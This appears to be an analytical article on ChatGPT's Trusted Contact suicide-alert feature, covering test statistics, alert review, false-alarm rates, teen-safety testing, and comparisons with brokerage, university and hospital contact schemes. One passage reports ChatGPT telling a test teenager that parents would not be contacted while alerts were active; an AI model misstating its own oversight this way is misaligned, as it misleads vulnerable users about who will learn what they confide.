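Suppose ChatGPT makes an enrolment offer in some fixed share p of conversations like these. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no offers at all in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10 runs this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26, and for 100 runs 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

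A tester who sees no offer in ten runs can't rule out that ChatGPT makes the offer in about a quarter of such conversations. If the true rate were higher than 26%, ten runs would produce at least one offer more than 95% of the time. A hundred runs without an offer lower that limit to about 3%. For larger numbers of runs, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so getting it below 1% takes about 300.

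A hundred runs may sound like plenty, but the design above uses them up quickly. Five grades of message on two kinds of account make ten combinations, so each gets only ten runs. Imagine that ChatGPT makes offers only on older accounts, only when someone states an intention to act, and then only a quarter of the time. The test would miss this completely in about 6% of attempts:

(1 − 0.25)¹⁰ ≈ 0.056

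The 3% limit would still be correct as an average over all the combinations, but it would hide the result for the combination that matters most. To get the limit down to 3% for each combination, testers would need to run each one 100 times. That makes 1,000 conversations, which is a lot of work for a newsroom.

The number of accounts matters as well as the number of conversations. OpenAI might show the offer to only a fifth of accounts, as companies often do in trials. A tester who ran 50 conversations on each of two accounts would have a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of picking two accounts that never see it. In that case, none of the 100 runs would show the offer, and the 3% limit would be badly wrong for users in general. The tester would need 14 randomly chosen accounts to bring the chance of missing every account in that fifth below 5%.

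Finding an offer is much more informative than not finding one. A single clear example would show that ChatGPT sometimes offers the feature, although it would give little indication of how often. One offer in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. Comparing groups is harder still. Suppose the older accounts produced five offers in 50 runs and the new ones produced none in 50. If account age had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time.

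A sensible test would therefore start with older accounts and the most serious messages, where an offer seems most likely, and run the full design only if an offer appears or someone needs a firm upper limit. OpenAI could answer the question much faster by saying whether ChatGPT offers enrolment and, if so, how many people have seen an offer.

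## What happens after enrolment when ChatGPT detects a risk

After a contact accepts, OpenAI can alert them only if its software flags a conversation and a trained reviewer then judges the risk to be serious.

### From a message to an alert

The software looks for talk of suicide that suggests "a serious safety concern", in the words of OpenAI's help page. OpenAI doesn't define "serious" there, so users can't tell in advance what would lead to an alert. OpenAI also says reviewers "may" look at what the software detects, so some detections may never reach a person.

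ChatGPT warns the user before the reviewers decide. This gives the user a chance to call the contact first, which some people may find easier once they know the contact might be alerted anyway. Others may stop writing, or write less openly next time. OpenAI doesn't describe a way to cancel an alert at this point. The user could remove the contact in Settings, but it is unclear whether that would stop an alert already under review.

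A small team then reviews the case. At launch OpenAI wrote that "we strive to review these safety notifications in under one hour", but it didn't say how often it expected to meet this target. The target also covers only the review, which is one part of the delay. Suppose a user starts writing about suicide at 10 a.m., the software flags the conversation at 10:40, and a reviewer approves the alert at 11:30. If the contact doesn't see the alert until 1 p.m., three hours have passed since the first message, even though OpenAI met its target.

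OpenAI doesn't say what happens if the contact doesn't respond. When it introduced parental alerts in 2025, OpenAI said it was working out when to involve the police or emergency services if a teenager's life was in danger and it couldn't reach a parent. Its descriptions of Trusted Contact include no similar plan, so the process may end if the contact's phone is off.

### What the contact receives

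The alert can arrive by email, text message or WhatsApp, or inside ChatGPT if the contact has an account. Engadget reported at launch that the alert first says the user "may be going through a difficult time" and encourages the contact to check in. The contact can then open a fuller message, which mentions suicide. This split could keep the word "suicide" off the phone's lock screen, where other people might see it.

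The sample alert on OpenAI's help page tells recipients that they are getting it because they are the user's trusted contact. It links to advice on starting a conversation with the user and tells contacts they aren't responsible for keeping the user safe. It also warns that the system may have misread the user's conversation with ChatGPT, and recommends emergency services or a crisis line if the contact fears for the user's immediate safety.

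OpenAI doesn't share anything the user wrote with the contact. The sample alert also gives only "recently" as the time of the conversation. The contact can see when OpenAI sent the alert, but can't tell whether the user wrote the messages an hour or two days before that. Adding the time would reveal very little about the chat and would help the contact decide how urgently to act.

OpenAI asks contacts to check in, listen and help the person find more support. It suggests a general opening, such as "I have been thinking about you", though ChatGPT has already warned the user, who may well guess why the contact is calling. If the contact is worried about suicide, OpenAI advises asking about it plainly, because research shows that asking doesn't increase suicidal thoughts. If the person says yes, it advises continuing the conversation and asking whether they are thinking of acting soon. It also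 warns against minimising the person's feelings or making them feel guilty.

The contact might then offer to call a crisis line with the user, and should agree on a time to talk again. If the user doesn't answer, OpenAI recommends trying another way to reach them or asking someone else they trust to check on them. It advises contacting emergency services if the user may be in immediate danger. A friend who lives far away could find this hard, because the alert gives little help in judging the danger and OpenAI doesn't list a home address among the details it shares.

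### Who learns what

The contact never sees the chat, but OpenAI's reviewers may. They probably need more than a single message, because a sentence like "I can't do this any more" could be about an exam. The help pages don't specify how much of the conversation reviewers read or whether they know whose it is. Enrolling may therefore expose a user's words to strangers at the company, though some people would prefer that to a friend reading them.

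Even without a transcript, the contact learns from the alert that the user may have discussed suicide with ChatGPT, which is very private information. This happens even if the reviewers were wrong. The user ticked a consent box when enrolling, perhaps months earlier, and can't undo the disclosure.

OpenAI also holds information about the contact, even if that person doesn't use ChatGPT. This includes their name, their email address or phone number, and whether they accepted the invitation, declined it or let it expire. OpenAI says it uses these details only to run the feature and keep it secure. It may share them with its service providers, and with authorities or others when required by law or necessary to protect someone's safety.

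### Self-harm or suicide?

OpenAI's launch post describes an alert for users who may have discussed harming themselves. Its August help page refers only to suicide, but people can injure themselves without wanting to die. If OpenAI had narrowed the feature over the summer, some of those people would have lost a protection they signed up for.

A change over the summer is unlikely, because OpenAI's help page already used "suicide" throughout by early June. Around the launch, Tom's Guide quoted a sample alert about a user who had "discussed suicide", and Engadget described similar wording. The two terms were therefore in use within weeks of each other at most. The launch post most likely used "self-harm" as a broad term that includes suicide.

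This doesn't settle where the threshold lies, because OpenAI could have changed the software without updating its help pages, or updated the pages without changing the software. But someone who injures themselves without suicidal thoughts can't count on Trusted Contact. Parental alerts have a broader scope. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* says they cover "serious self-harm concerns", while Trusted Contact is for concerns "involving suicide".

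### Missed cases and false alarms

Human review can remove some but not all of the false alarms that come from searching for something rare. The following example uses invented numbers because OpenAI's launch post and help pages don't include error rates for Trusted Contact.

Suppose the software screens a million conversations by enrolled users, and one in 1,000 involves a serious risk of suicide. Suppose also that it flags 90% of those conversations and 1% of the others, and that reviewers then approve an alert for 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones.

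| | Real risk | No real risk | Total | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conversations screened** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | |
| **Flagged by the software** | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 92% |
| **Alerts after human review** | 810 | about 500 | about 1,310 | 38% |

92% of the software's flags are wrong, even though it seems accurate. The reviewers reject 95% of the wrong flags, but more than a third of the alerts are still false. No alert is sent for 190 of the 1,000 real cases, because the software misses 100 and the reviewers reject the other 90.

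False flags also affect users whose contacts never receive an alert. ChatGPT warns every user whose conversation goes to review, so in this example it would send 9,990 warnings over harmless conversations. In about 9,490 of those cases, the user would read that OpenAI might notify their contact, but OpenAI would send the contact nothing. The help pages mention no follow-up message telling the user that reviewers decided against an alert, so the user could be left wondering whether their contact was notified.

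The result depends a lot on how common real risk is. People who enrol may be more likely than average to have suicidal thoughts, since that is the reason to enrol. If one conversation in 100 involved a serious risk, a much smaller share of flags and alerts would be wrong, even with the same software and reviewers. About 52% of the flags would be wrong before review, and 6% of the alerts would be wrong after it.

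OpenAI could also make the software stricter. In the earlier example with one real case in 1,000, suppose the software caught only 70% of real cases but wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the rest. About 7% of the alerts would be false instead of 38%, but 370 people at risk would go without an alert, almost twice as many as before.

Stricter software would save staff time. At five minutes a case, staff would need about 908 hours to review the 10,890 flags in the first version, but about 142 hours for the 1,699 in the strict version. A company trying to review everything within an hour might be tempted to use the strict version. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, one critic found it "really hard to imagine" that OpenAI had hired enough people to review troubling chats thoroughly.

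Small error rates also add up for people who use ChatGPT often. In the first version of the example, a harmless conversation has a 0.05% chance of causing a false alert (1% × 5%). Someone who has 1,000 harmless conversations in a year would have a 39% chance of at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The errors wouldn't be spread evenly across users. A novelist writing about a death, or someone grieving for a friend who died by suicide, would probably cause far more false alarms than someone asking for recipes. A contact who had already received two false alarms might respond more slowly to the third alert. The system would probably also miss some people repeatedly, because someone who only hints at suicide in one conversation is likely to only hint in the next.

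A false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed crisis. It may lead to an awkward phone call and some loss of privacy, but if ChatGPT misses a real crisis, there could be nobody to step in. OpenAI made this argument for alerting parents, and it applies to adults too. But an adult who is embarrassed by a false alarm can remove their contact, and then OpenAI has nobody to alert in a real crisis.

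### The October 2026 tests

The closest thing to an outside test of such a system is an assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, which Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published on 7 October 2026. The institute takes money from charities and industry, including some companies whose products it evaluates, but says it has full control over its findings. It let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors. OpenAI had consulted Common Sense Media when designing its parental controls in 2025.

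Testers posed as four invented teenagers on the more than a dozen new accounts that never produced an alert, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). One was suicidal, one self-harmed and two had eating disorders. The testers varied the length of the conversations, starting at under five minutes, to find when an alert would go out. All the conversations were explicit from the first few exchanges.

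The four alerts on other accounts came during weeks-long tests of how ChatGPT replies to teenagers in crisis. Before ChatGPT for Teens launched in August, testers sent 990 prompts from an account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 541 of them called for a crisis resource. Two alerts came, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, the testers used a different account to send 450 prompts, 251 of which called for a crisis resource. They again received two alerts, but each arrived within an hour of testing on the topic.

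After the launch, OpenAI sent only one alert about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, even though the conversations on those topics continued. Dividing these two alerts by the 251 prompts would give a misleading detection rate, because one alert can cover many messages.

Those two alerts were also much faster than earlier ones. When Common Sense Media tested the system in November 2025, alerts took from 24 hours to more than 48, and some never came, Engadget reported. But the institute still thinks an hour is too slow. In its tests of mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar messages led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

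The testers also scored ChatGPT's replies. The share of replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm that named a crisis line fell from 88% before the launch to 77% after it. Across all 201 distinct prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The institute acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not explain the differences.

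OpenAI responded that the tests did not "accurately reflect" how its safeguards work. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, a spokesperson said most of the testing may have finished "before activation of parental controls was complete". This more likely refers to activation on the test accounts, because the spokesperson also cited the delay after linking, though Tech Times UK took it to mean the launch of the controls. Tech Times UK also quotes an OpenAI representative as saying that, after linking, the company has committed to alerting parents in less than an hour.

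On that reading, OpenAI has a reasonable point, because some of the test accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours that OpenAI says alerts need. Others had been linked long enough, but the institute didn't say how many. If all of the accounts (at least 13) had been, the lack of alerts suggests, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 21% of such conversations lead to one. If only six had been, the limit rises to 39%. Most parents would expect a rate far higher than 39% after an hour of explicit talk about suicide.

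Two of the four invented teenagers had eating disorders. OpenAI didn't switch on eating-disorder alerts until 10 September, partway through the second round of tests, so earlier conversations could not have triggered them.

At the start of August, OpenAI's help page on parental controls didn't mention the delay after linking that the company cites in its defence. OpenAI added it to a help article after the institute's tests. Until then, a parent who linked accounts because they were worried about that evening would have had no reason to think the alerts weren't working yet.

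The institute's explanation, that alerts depend on an account's history, fits its results, but so does a simpler one. The two accounts that produced alerts had sent hundreds of crisis messages, so they had many more chances to set one off. Suppose every crisis message had the same small chance of causing an alert, whatever the account's history. Two alerts from 541 messages would put that chance at about 0.37%. If 13 new accounts each sent 30 such messages, they would produce no alerts at all about 24% of the time:

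(1 − 2/541)³⁹⁰ ≈ 0.24

With the later account's rate of two alerts in 251 messages, the figure drops to about 4%, which favours the institute's explanation. Both figures are imprecise because the 30 messages are a guess and messages in the same conversation aren't really independent. Either way, a teenager who reveals suicidal thoughts for the first time can't count on an alert reaching a parent.

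### How far the results apply to Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact follows much the same steps as the parental alerts it builds on. If the two share software or staff, the missing parental alerts are a serious reason to worry that alerts about adults could go missing too. It's unclear from OpenAI's descriptions whether they do, or whether the company uses the same threshold for a 13-year-old as for a 40-year-old.

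Only one of the four invented teenagers was mainly suicidal, so the test on new accounts includes just a few conversations of the kind Trusted Contact is for. The delay after a parent links accounts may not apply to Trusted Contact. OpenAI writes that alerts are possible once the contact accepts, and mentions no further wait. But it didn't mention the wait for parents at first, so an adult who has just enrolled might sensibly allow a few hours for alerts to start working.

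Trusted Contact should be easier to test than parental alerts because the user gets a warning. When no parental alert arrived, the institute couldn't tell whether the software had missed the conversation, the reviewers had rejected it or the message hadn't been delivered. If an enrolled adult gets no warning, the conversation never went to review. If they get one but the contact hears nothing within a day, the problem is in the review or the delivery. Test runs that produce no warning also don't use any of the reviewers' time.

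In August, Torney and Radesky asked OpenAI in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how long parental alerts take and how often its systems fail to send them. In October, the institute wrote that OpenAI had published no data that would let outsiders check its claims for individual teen features. Users would learn far more from Trusted Contact's alert times and failure rates than from any test on teenagers' accounts.

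During the tests, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact their parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and alerts were on. If ChatGPT similarly told an enrolled adult that nobody else would hear about a conversation, the user might confide something because of that and then learn that OpenAI could alert their contact. They might reasonably feel deceived, at a time when they badly need to trust someone. Contacts can also be misled if they take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well, so a worried friend should call without waiting for one.

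## When people should be asked to name a contact

OpenAI can alert only a contact whom the user has already named, so it matters a lot whether and when ChatGPT asks users to name one. At present, adults have to find the setting themselves. ChatGPT could instead ask every adult who opens an account, or ask when someone's messages suggest distress.

| When the question comes | Who it reaches | Who it misses | Main cost |
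|---|---|---|---|
| **Never (the user finds the setting)** | People who hear of the feature and want it | People who never hear of it or keep putting it off | Almost none for other users |
| **At sign-up, for every adult** | Nearly everyone who opens a new account, most of them well | Existing users, people who chat without an account, and anyone who skips the screen | An extra step for everyone, and more false alarms |
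| **When distress appears** | People who write openly about how they feel | People who only hint, and others the software fails to recognise | A demanding request at a bad moment, probably too late for that night |

Most of the evidence for choosing between these designs comes from brokerage firms, a university and hospitals, which all differ from a chatbot in important ways.

### Brokers and their customers

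US brokers have had to ask a similar question since February 2018. Rule 4512 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, requires them to make reasonable efforts to get the name and contact details of a trusted contact when a customer opens an account. The broker can call that person if it can't reach the customer, or if it suspects that the customer is being exploited or is developing dementia. The contact has no power over the money. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 22-31*, asking is normally enough to satisfy the rule, and a customer who names nobody can still open the account.

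Take-up has grown slowly. Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues (2025), in *Investors in the United States*, surveyed 2,861 people with investments outside retirement accounts. In 2024, 42% said they had authorised a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021 and 36% in 2018. The 2018 figure is from the year the rule took effect, so we can't tell from these surveys how many investors had a contact before the rule, or how much of the take-up is due to it.

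Opening an account seems to be a good moment to ask. Of the investors with a contact, 65% had named them while opening an account, which is about 27% of all investors. Few of those without a contact describe having refused, since 81% didn't recall anyone asking them and only 10% did. Some of the 81% may have clicked past the question and forgotten it. Others may never have seen it, since just over half of all the investors had started investing at least ten years earlier, well before the rule.

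Nearly half of those without a contact (49%) said they would be willing to name one. If all of them did, take-up would reach about 68%:

42% + (53% × 49%) ≈ 68%

That figure is optimistic, because people who say yes in a survey may never do it. 28% said they wouldn't be willing, and 22% didn't know.

Who asks also matters. Among investors who often traded through a person, 70% had a trusted contact, compared with 39% of those who often traded on a website or app. The two groups overlap, and people with a financial adviser probably differ from app users in age and wealth, so being asked by a person doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, 39% is the better guide for ChatGPT, which can only ask on a screen.

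Even 39% may overestimate how many people would name a contact when asked at sign-up, because some of the investors it counts probably named theirs after opening the account. Brokers also don't have to tell the contact anything, whereas a ChatGPT contact must accept within a week. If 70% of contacts accepted (an invented figure), the 39% would fall to 27%. Naming someone who might hear that you are suicidal is also a much more personal decision than naming someone who might hear about a suspicious withdrawal.

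FINRA lists practices that brokers have found useful, including requiring customers to either name a contact or actively decline, putting a reminder on their account page, and asking again at periodic reviews. FINRA gives no take-up figures for any of these, so it is hard to know which works best. A compulsory question is probably as close as a trusted contact can come to being a default, because software can't choose a person's friend for them the way it can switch on a content filter for everyone.

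FINRA still wants more people to name a contact. In early 2026, its *Regulatory Notice 26-02* proposed letting brokers use the term "emergency contact" and customers apply one contact to all their accounts at a firm. FINRA has since filed the changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (FINRA, 2026). SIFMA, the brokers' trade body, supported the new term in its *FINRA Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), arguing that clients would understand it more easily and so name more contacts.

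### Students at Bristol

The University of Bristol's scheme is closer to Trusted Contact because it deals with mental health. Every student must name a "Trusted person" when registering, according to the university's *Student's Trusted person*. The university then asks each year whether it may inform that person if it has a serious concern about the student's welfare. Senior staff decide case by case whether to contact the person. They can also do so without the student's consent when the student's vital interests are at stake, a power that OpenAI doesn't claim over users who haven't enrolled.

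Nearly all students agree when the university asks everyone. *Notifying university students' emergency contacts in mental health emergencies* (2023), an analysis of Bristol's records, found that 91.2% of 29,799 students opted in during 2020 and 90.4% of 31,998 did in 2021. Students with probable depression were less likely to opt in, with an odds ratio of 0.63. This makes only a modest difference to the percentages because the odds of agreeing were so high. If 91.2% of other students agreed, their odds would be 0.912 ÷ 0.088, or about 10.4. Multiplying by 0.63 gives odds of about 6.5, so roughly 87% of students with probable depression would agree. The conversion is approximate because the ratio also adjusts for age, gender and other characteristics.

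Many of these students may have agreed without giving it much thought. For *Barriers to students opting-in to universities notifying emergency contacts* (2022), Linton, Biddle and colleagues surveyed 2,637 Bristol students in May 2019, about six months after they had registered. They found that 54% were unsure what they had chosen, about 25% remembered opting in and 18% remembered not opting in. Only 58% of those who remembered their choice had agreed.

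If someone ticks a box and forgets about it, that is weak consent to something as private as a suicide alert, and they could feel betrayed when a parent calls. This is less likely with Trusted Contact, because the user has to enter a particular person's details and gets a warning from ChatGPT before any alert. For the same reason, Trusted Contact is unlikely to come close to 91%.

The survey also found a wider gap by mental health than the university's records did. Among students who remembered their choice, 53% of those with moderate or severe symptoms of depression had opted in, compared with 64% of the others. For anxiety, the figures were 53% and 62%. Only 10% of the university's students responded, and almost half of those in the depression comparison had at least moderate symptoms, so they may not be typical. The survey measured symptoms months after registration, so some students may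 have become depressed after making their choice. Still, both studies suggest that the people most likely to need an alert are somewhat less willing to permit one.

### Not wanting to be a burden

Of the students who remembered not opting in, 320 explained why. The most common reason, given by 53, was that they didn't want their contact to worry. One student wrote that their mother would become far too anxious. Another said their family couldn't speak English and would worry without being able to do anything. Vaile Wright told NPR that many people feel they would burden others. This applies here too, since naming a contact means accepting that someone may have to worry about you.

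OpenAI bases its case for the feature on the finding that social connection protects people against suicide. But people with close friends differ in many other ways from people without them. An alert also doesn't create a friendship, so the feature can help only if it gets someone to use a connection they already have. A person who thinks they are a burden may have close friends and still refuse to name anyone.

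This is a good argument for asking early. Someone who feels well may see naming a contact as a sensible precaution, but may see it as one more demand on a friend after becoming depressed. The lower take-up among depressed students in the Bristol studies is consistent with this, but doesn't prove it, because the studies didn't follow students from feeling well to being depressed.

The next most common reasons were more practical. Twenty-eight students preferred to tell the contact themselves, 27 wanted to handle the situation on their own, and 24 hadn't known they could opt in, even though the university had asked everyone. ChatGPT's warning partly meets the first group's preference, since it gives users a chance to speak to their contact before an alert goes out.

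Some students who had declined would still understand if the university contacted someone because they were suicidal. Linton and colleagues also cite a survey of 14,072 undergraduates across the UK, in which 66% were happy for the university to contact their parents if they were in extreme difficulty, 15% were happy for it to do so in any circumstances, and 18% never wanted it to. Trusted Contact covers only serious concerns about suicide, so people who would refuse a broader scheme might agree to name a contact if the question made this clear.

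### What hospitals ask people in distress

Clinicians already ask suicidal patients whom they could call. They do so as part of safety planning, a short exercise in which patient and clinician write a plan for the next crisis. *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons* describes its usual six parts:

- the patient's own warning signs
- ways to cope alone
- company that can provide distraction
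- trusted friends or relatives to ask for help
- mental health services to contact
- steps to make the patient's surroundings safer

*Suicide Safety Planning* notes that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Suicide Prevention Resource Center are among the bodies that recommend safety planning for people at risk of suicide.

The results for adults are encouraging. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* cites a relative risk of 0.57 for suicide attempts and deaths combined, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.80. If 100 out of 1,000 patients would otherwise attempt or die by suicide, about 57 would do so with safety planning, and plausibly anywhere from 41 to 80. In a randomised trial across eight emergency departments, described in the same article, suicides and suicide-related healthcare visits fell by 43% after staff increased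 both screening for suicide risk and safety planning, so we can't credit the whole drop to the plans.

The best-known study, from 2018, tested safety plans combined with follow-up phone calls for military veterans treated in emergency departments. Over six months, suicidal behaviour was about half as common in this group as in patients who got the usual care, and the group had twice the odds of attending an outpatient mental health visit. The article on young people calls the study a randomised trial, but *Exploring the experiences of mental health professionals* describes it as a cohort comparison. The two groups in a cohort comparison may have differed from the start, so it deserves less weight than a randomised trial.

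Evidence for children and teenagers is much weaker. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) combined five studies of safety planning on its own and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts or attempts. The studies had a moderate to high risk of bias, so the analysis could have missed a real benefit. The review *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* concluded that safety plans seem to work better with follow-up calls and coordinated care than alone.

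Trusted Contact uses one of the six parts of a safety plan, and these results don't isolate the effect of that part. In a safety plan the patient decides when to call, whereas ChatGPT may alert the contact on the user's behalf. A clinician can also ask whether a proposed contact would help, and can suggest someone else. Entering a contact's name and email address in a form therefore shouldn't be expected to produce the same 43% reduction.

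The hospital evidence suggests that people can usefully plan for a crisis soon after having one. But these patients made their plans with a trained person in the room, and a chatbot user may be alone. *Computer Administered Safety Planning for Individuals at Risk for Suicide* comes closest to the chatbot case. It describes the development and usability testing of a computer program that takes people through making a plan. Those tests don't establish that the program prevents suicide attempts.

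The second version of the Youth-Nominated Support Team relied much more heavily on the named person. Suicidal teenagers named adults who checked in with them every week for three months after they left hospital, according to *A Further Look at Therapeutic Interventions for Suicide Attempts and Self-Harm*. The adults did this whether or not the teenager seemed to be in danger, whereas a Trusted Contact may hear nothing for years and then receive one short message. If regular contact is what helps, OpenAI's advice that users discuss check-ins with a friend beforehand could matter as much as the alert.

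### Comparing the numbers

A question that appears only in distress depends on the software recognising the distress. Suppose it recognises 60% of the people in serious trouble. To enrol as many of them as a sign-up question would, it has to persuade a larger share of those who see it, by a factor of:

1 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.7

If 39% of people named someone at sign-up, which is probably a generous estimate, 65% of those asked later would have to name someone to match that. The Bristol findings make that look unlikely, although someone who has just frightened themselves might be more willing than a student filling in a registration form. The comparison also assumes that everyone at risk saw the sign-up question. In the first year after OpenAI introduced it, most wouldn't have seen it because they already had accounts, so OpenAI would have to show it to existing users as well.

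Asking at sign-up would take up far more of users' attention. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users, or about one in 670, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Everyone else would be answering in case of a later crisis, which might never come. The share would be higher over a year, because different people go through crises in different weeks. At Bristol, staff decided to involve a contact 98 times in 2021–22, according to Universities UK's *Suicide-safer universities* (2022). That is about once for every 330 students.

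If the question took each of 100 million adults ten seconds, it would take about 278,000 hours in total. Ten seconds is trivial for any one person, and people already spend longer than that on cookie notices. False alarms are a more serious problem. At the invented error rates used earlier, every million harmless conversations by enrolled users would produce about 500 false alarms. Enrolling many people who are well would therefore send many more worrying messages to their friends and require a bigger review team to keep delays short.

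Leaving the feature in settings avoids most of this. The people who enrol are likely to have a reason to, so a larger share of their alerts should be correct. But it doesn't reach people who have never heard of the feature, and the brokerage survey suggests that many of them might agree to name a contact if asked.

### Skipping, alarm and candour

People skip sign-up screens because they want to get to the product. Students opening an account to finish an essay may find a question about suicide alarming or odd, and some might abandon the sign-up. The brokerage and Bristol figures don't measure these reactions. Brokers can introduce the subject gently by mentioning a lost phone number or a natural disaster, but OpenAI can't do the same without being vague about what the contact is for.

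The brokers' preferred wording, "emergency contact", could backfire. Universities UK, which represents British universities, warns that many people answer an emergency contact form with physical accidents in mind, and it recommends giving at least one example that involves mental health. The term might therefore lead more ChatGPT users to name someone while leaving them less sure what they had agreed to. A slightly lower take-up would be acceptable if users knew what the alert was about.

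The worry about candour is harder to answer. Samaritans (2026) reports hearing that AI can feel private and non-judgemental. If ChatGPT responds to someone's first mention of suicide by asking for a friend's email address, it may stop feeling that way. The person may wonder whether ChatGPT is about to alert the friend, even though it can't do so until the friend agrees to be a contact.

The "no-suicide contract" is a rough parallel. Doctors used to ask some patients to promise not to act on suicidal thoughts and to seek help in a crisis. *Safety Planning*, an article on hospital discharge, reports that there is no evidence these promises reduced suicidal behaviour, and that patients might hide their thoughts for fear of disappointing the doctor. Trusted Contact requires no such promise, but it does attach a consequence to being honest, so users could hide their thoughts too.

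Whether that does harm depends on where the person turns next. The feature has arguably worked if they stop writing to ChatGPT and call a sister instead. But if they stop telling anyone, they lose an outlet and OpenAI loses its chance to notice. Asking at sign-up carries less of this risk than asking during a crisis, because the question isn't a reaction to something the user has just confided.

### Contacts who are unsafe, and people with none

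Some users have reasons not to name the obvious contact. One Bristol student described an abusive family. Another said their parents didn't believe in mental health problems, and a third had named a scholarship provider as their contact and feared losing the money. Universities UK notes that LGBTQ+ students who aren't out to their families may not want to list a parent. In Bristol's records, students whose gender identity differed from their sex were less likely to opt in, as were lesbian, gay and bisexual students.

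OpenAI advises choosing someone the user feels comfortable being honest with and trusts to respond with care. This is sensible, but a controlling partner may insist on being the contact. The user could remove the partner later, but ChatGPT would notify the partner, which could be dangerous for someone living with an abuser. Removing contacts silently would be safer for these users, though people removed by other users might then believe they were still contacts.

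When a broker puts a hold on a payment because it suspects exploitation, it normally has to tell the customer's trusted contact within two business days, unless it reasonably believes that the contact is involved. OpenAI's launch post and setup guide describe no similar exception. A reviewer who sees that a user is afraid of their contact might well hold back the alert, but users have no assurance of this.

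Asking at sign-up could make matters worse if the user's partner is sitting beside them. Asking when the user is in distress lets them consider who feels safe at that point, but they may be less able to weigh the choice. No timing solves the problem completely. It would help to tell people on the screen that they needn't choose a partner or relative, and to let them change their mind without the contact finding out.

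Other people have nobody to name. Some students in the Bristol survey had lost their parents or become estranged from them, and some international students had no family in the country. For a lonely person, an empty box marked "trusted contact" could confirm their fear that they have no one. A prompt should therefore offer an alternative, such as a crisis line, and treat "I don't have anyone right now" as an ordinary answer. Holly Wilcox's proposal that a trained counsellor join the conversation deserves serious consideration partly because it would work for people without a friend to call.

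### The case for leaving people alone

Some people will think this is none of a software company's business. A 27-year-old at Bristol called the university's scheme "repulsive, infantilising and sinister" and wanted staff to talk directly to any student they were concerned about. A discreet setting accommodates that view because people aren't pressed to think about suicide while planning a holiday and don't have to explain a refusal.

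In OpenAI's launch post, Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, praised helping people identify a trusted person "in advance" while "preserving their choice and autonomy". His words favour planning early over asking during a crisis, but they are compatible with either a setting or a sign-up question. Financial planners' organisations similarly say that trusted contacts in brokerage protect clients while maintaining their autonomy (CFP Board, FPA and NAPFA).

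A question with a clear "no" button also preserves choice, arguably better than a setting many people don't know exists, because someone who has never heard of the feature hasn't decided against it. The objection is stronger against repeated prompts or a design that makes "no" hard to find. It also applies to what OpenAI might do later, since a company that gets tens of millions of users to name a contact for one purpose may be tempted to use those details for another. Users have to trust its assurances.

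Suicide-prevention groups tend to favour involving friends and family more, with the person's agreement where possible. Universities UK published its guide with support from PAPYRUS, a youth suicide-prevention charity. Some bereaved parents had told universities that earlier contact might have let them step in. James Murray, whose son Ben died in his first year at Bristol, wanted every university to adopt the opt-in scheme, according to BBC News' *Students back mental health alerts following Bristol suicides*. Samaritans suggests using a chatbot to prepare what to say to someone you trust. This needs no enrolment, so ChatGPT could offer it to anyone who declines to name a contact.

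### Asking more than once

The three designs can be combined. Universities UK recommends asking students to name a contact when they enrol, asking them to update the details every year, and raising the subject again when they first seek support. It recommends this because choices change. A student who named a parent in September may prefer a friend by March if the trouble involves drugs or failing grades.

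ChatGPT could follow much the same pattern. It could ask adults once, perhaps a week after they sign up, when they are no longer rushing to get started, and accept "no" without argument. A yearly reminder would prompt users to update old phone numbers and replace contacts who are no longer friends. After a conversation about suicide, ChatGPT should first deal with the immediate danger by encouraging the user to call someone or contact a crisis line. It could wait a day or two before offering to let the user name a contact. Some users might not come back by then, but those who did could choose when they were calmer, which is closer to how safety planning works in hospitals.

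Suppose 39% of adults at risk name a contact at the first request. Suppose also that the software recognises distress in 60% of the others and that 30% of those then agree. The second request would add about 11 percentage points:

0.61 × 0.60 × 0.30 ≈ 0.11

Half the group would then have named someone, though some contacts may not accept. The 30% is a guess, and people who have said no once may be harder to persuade. Even so, most of the gain in this example comes from the first question, which needs no detection software and can reach people before they are in trouble.
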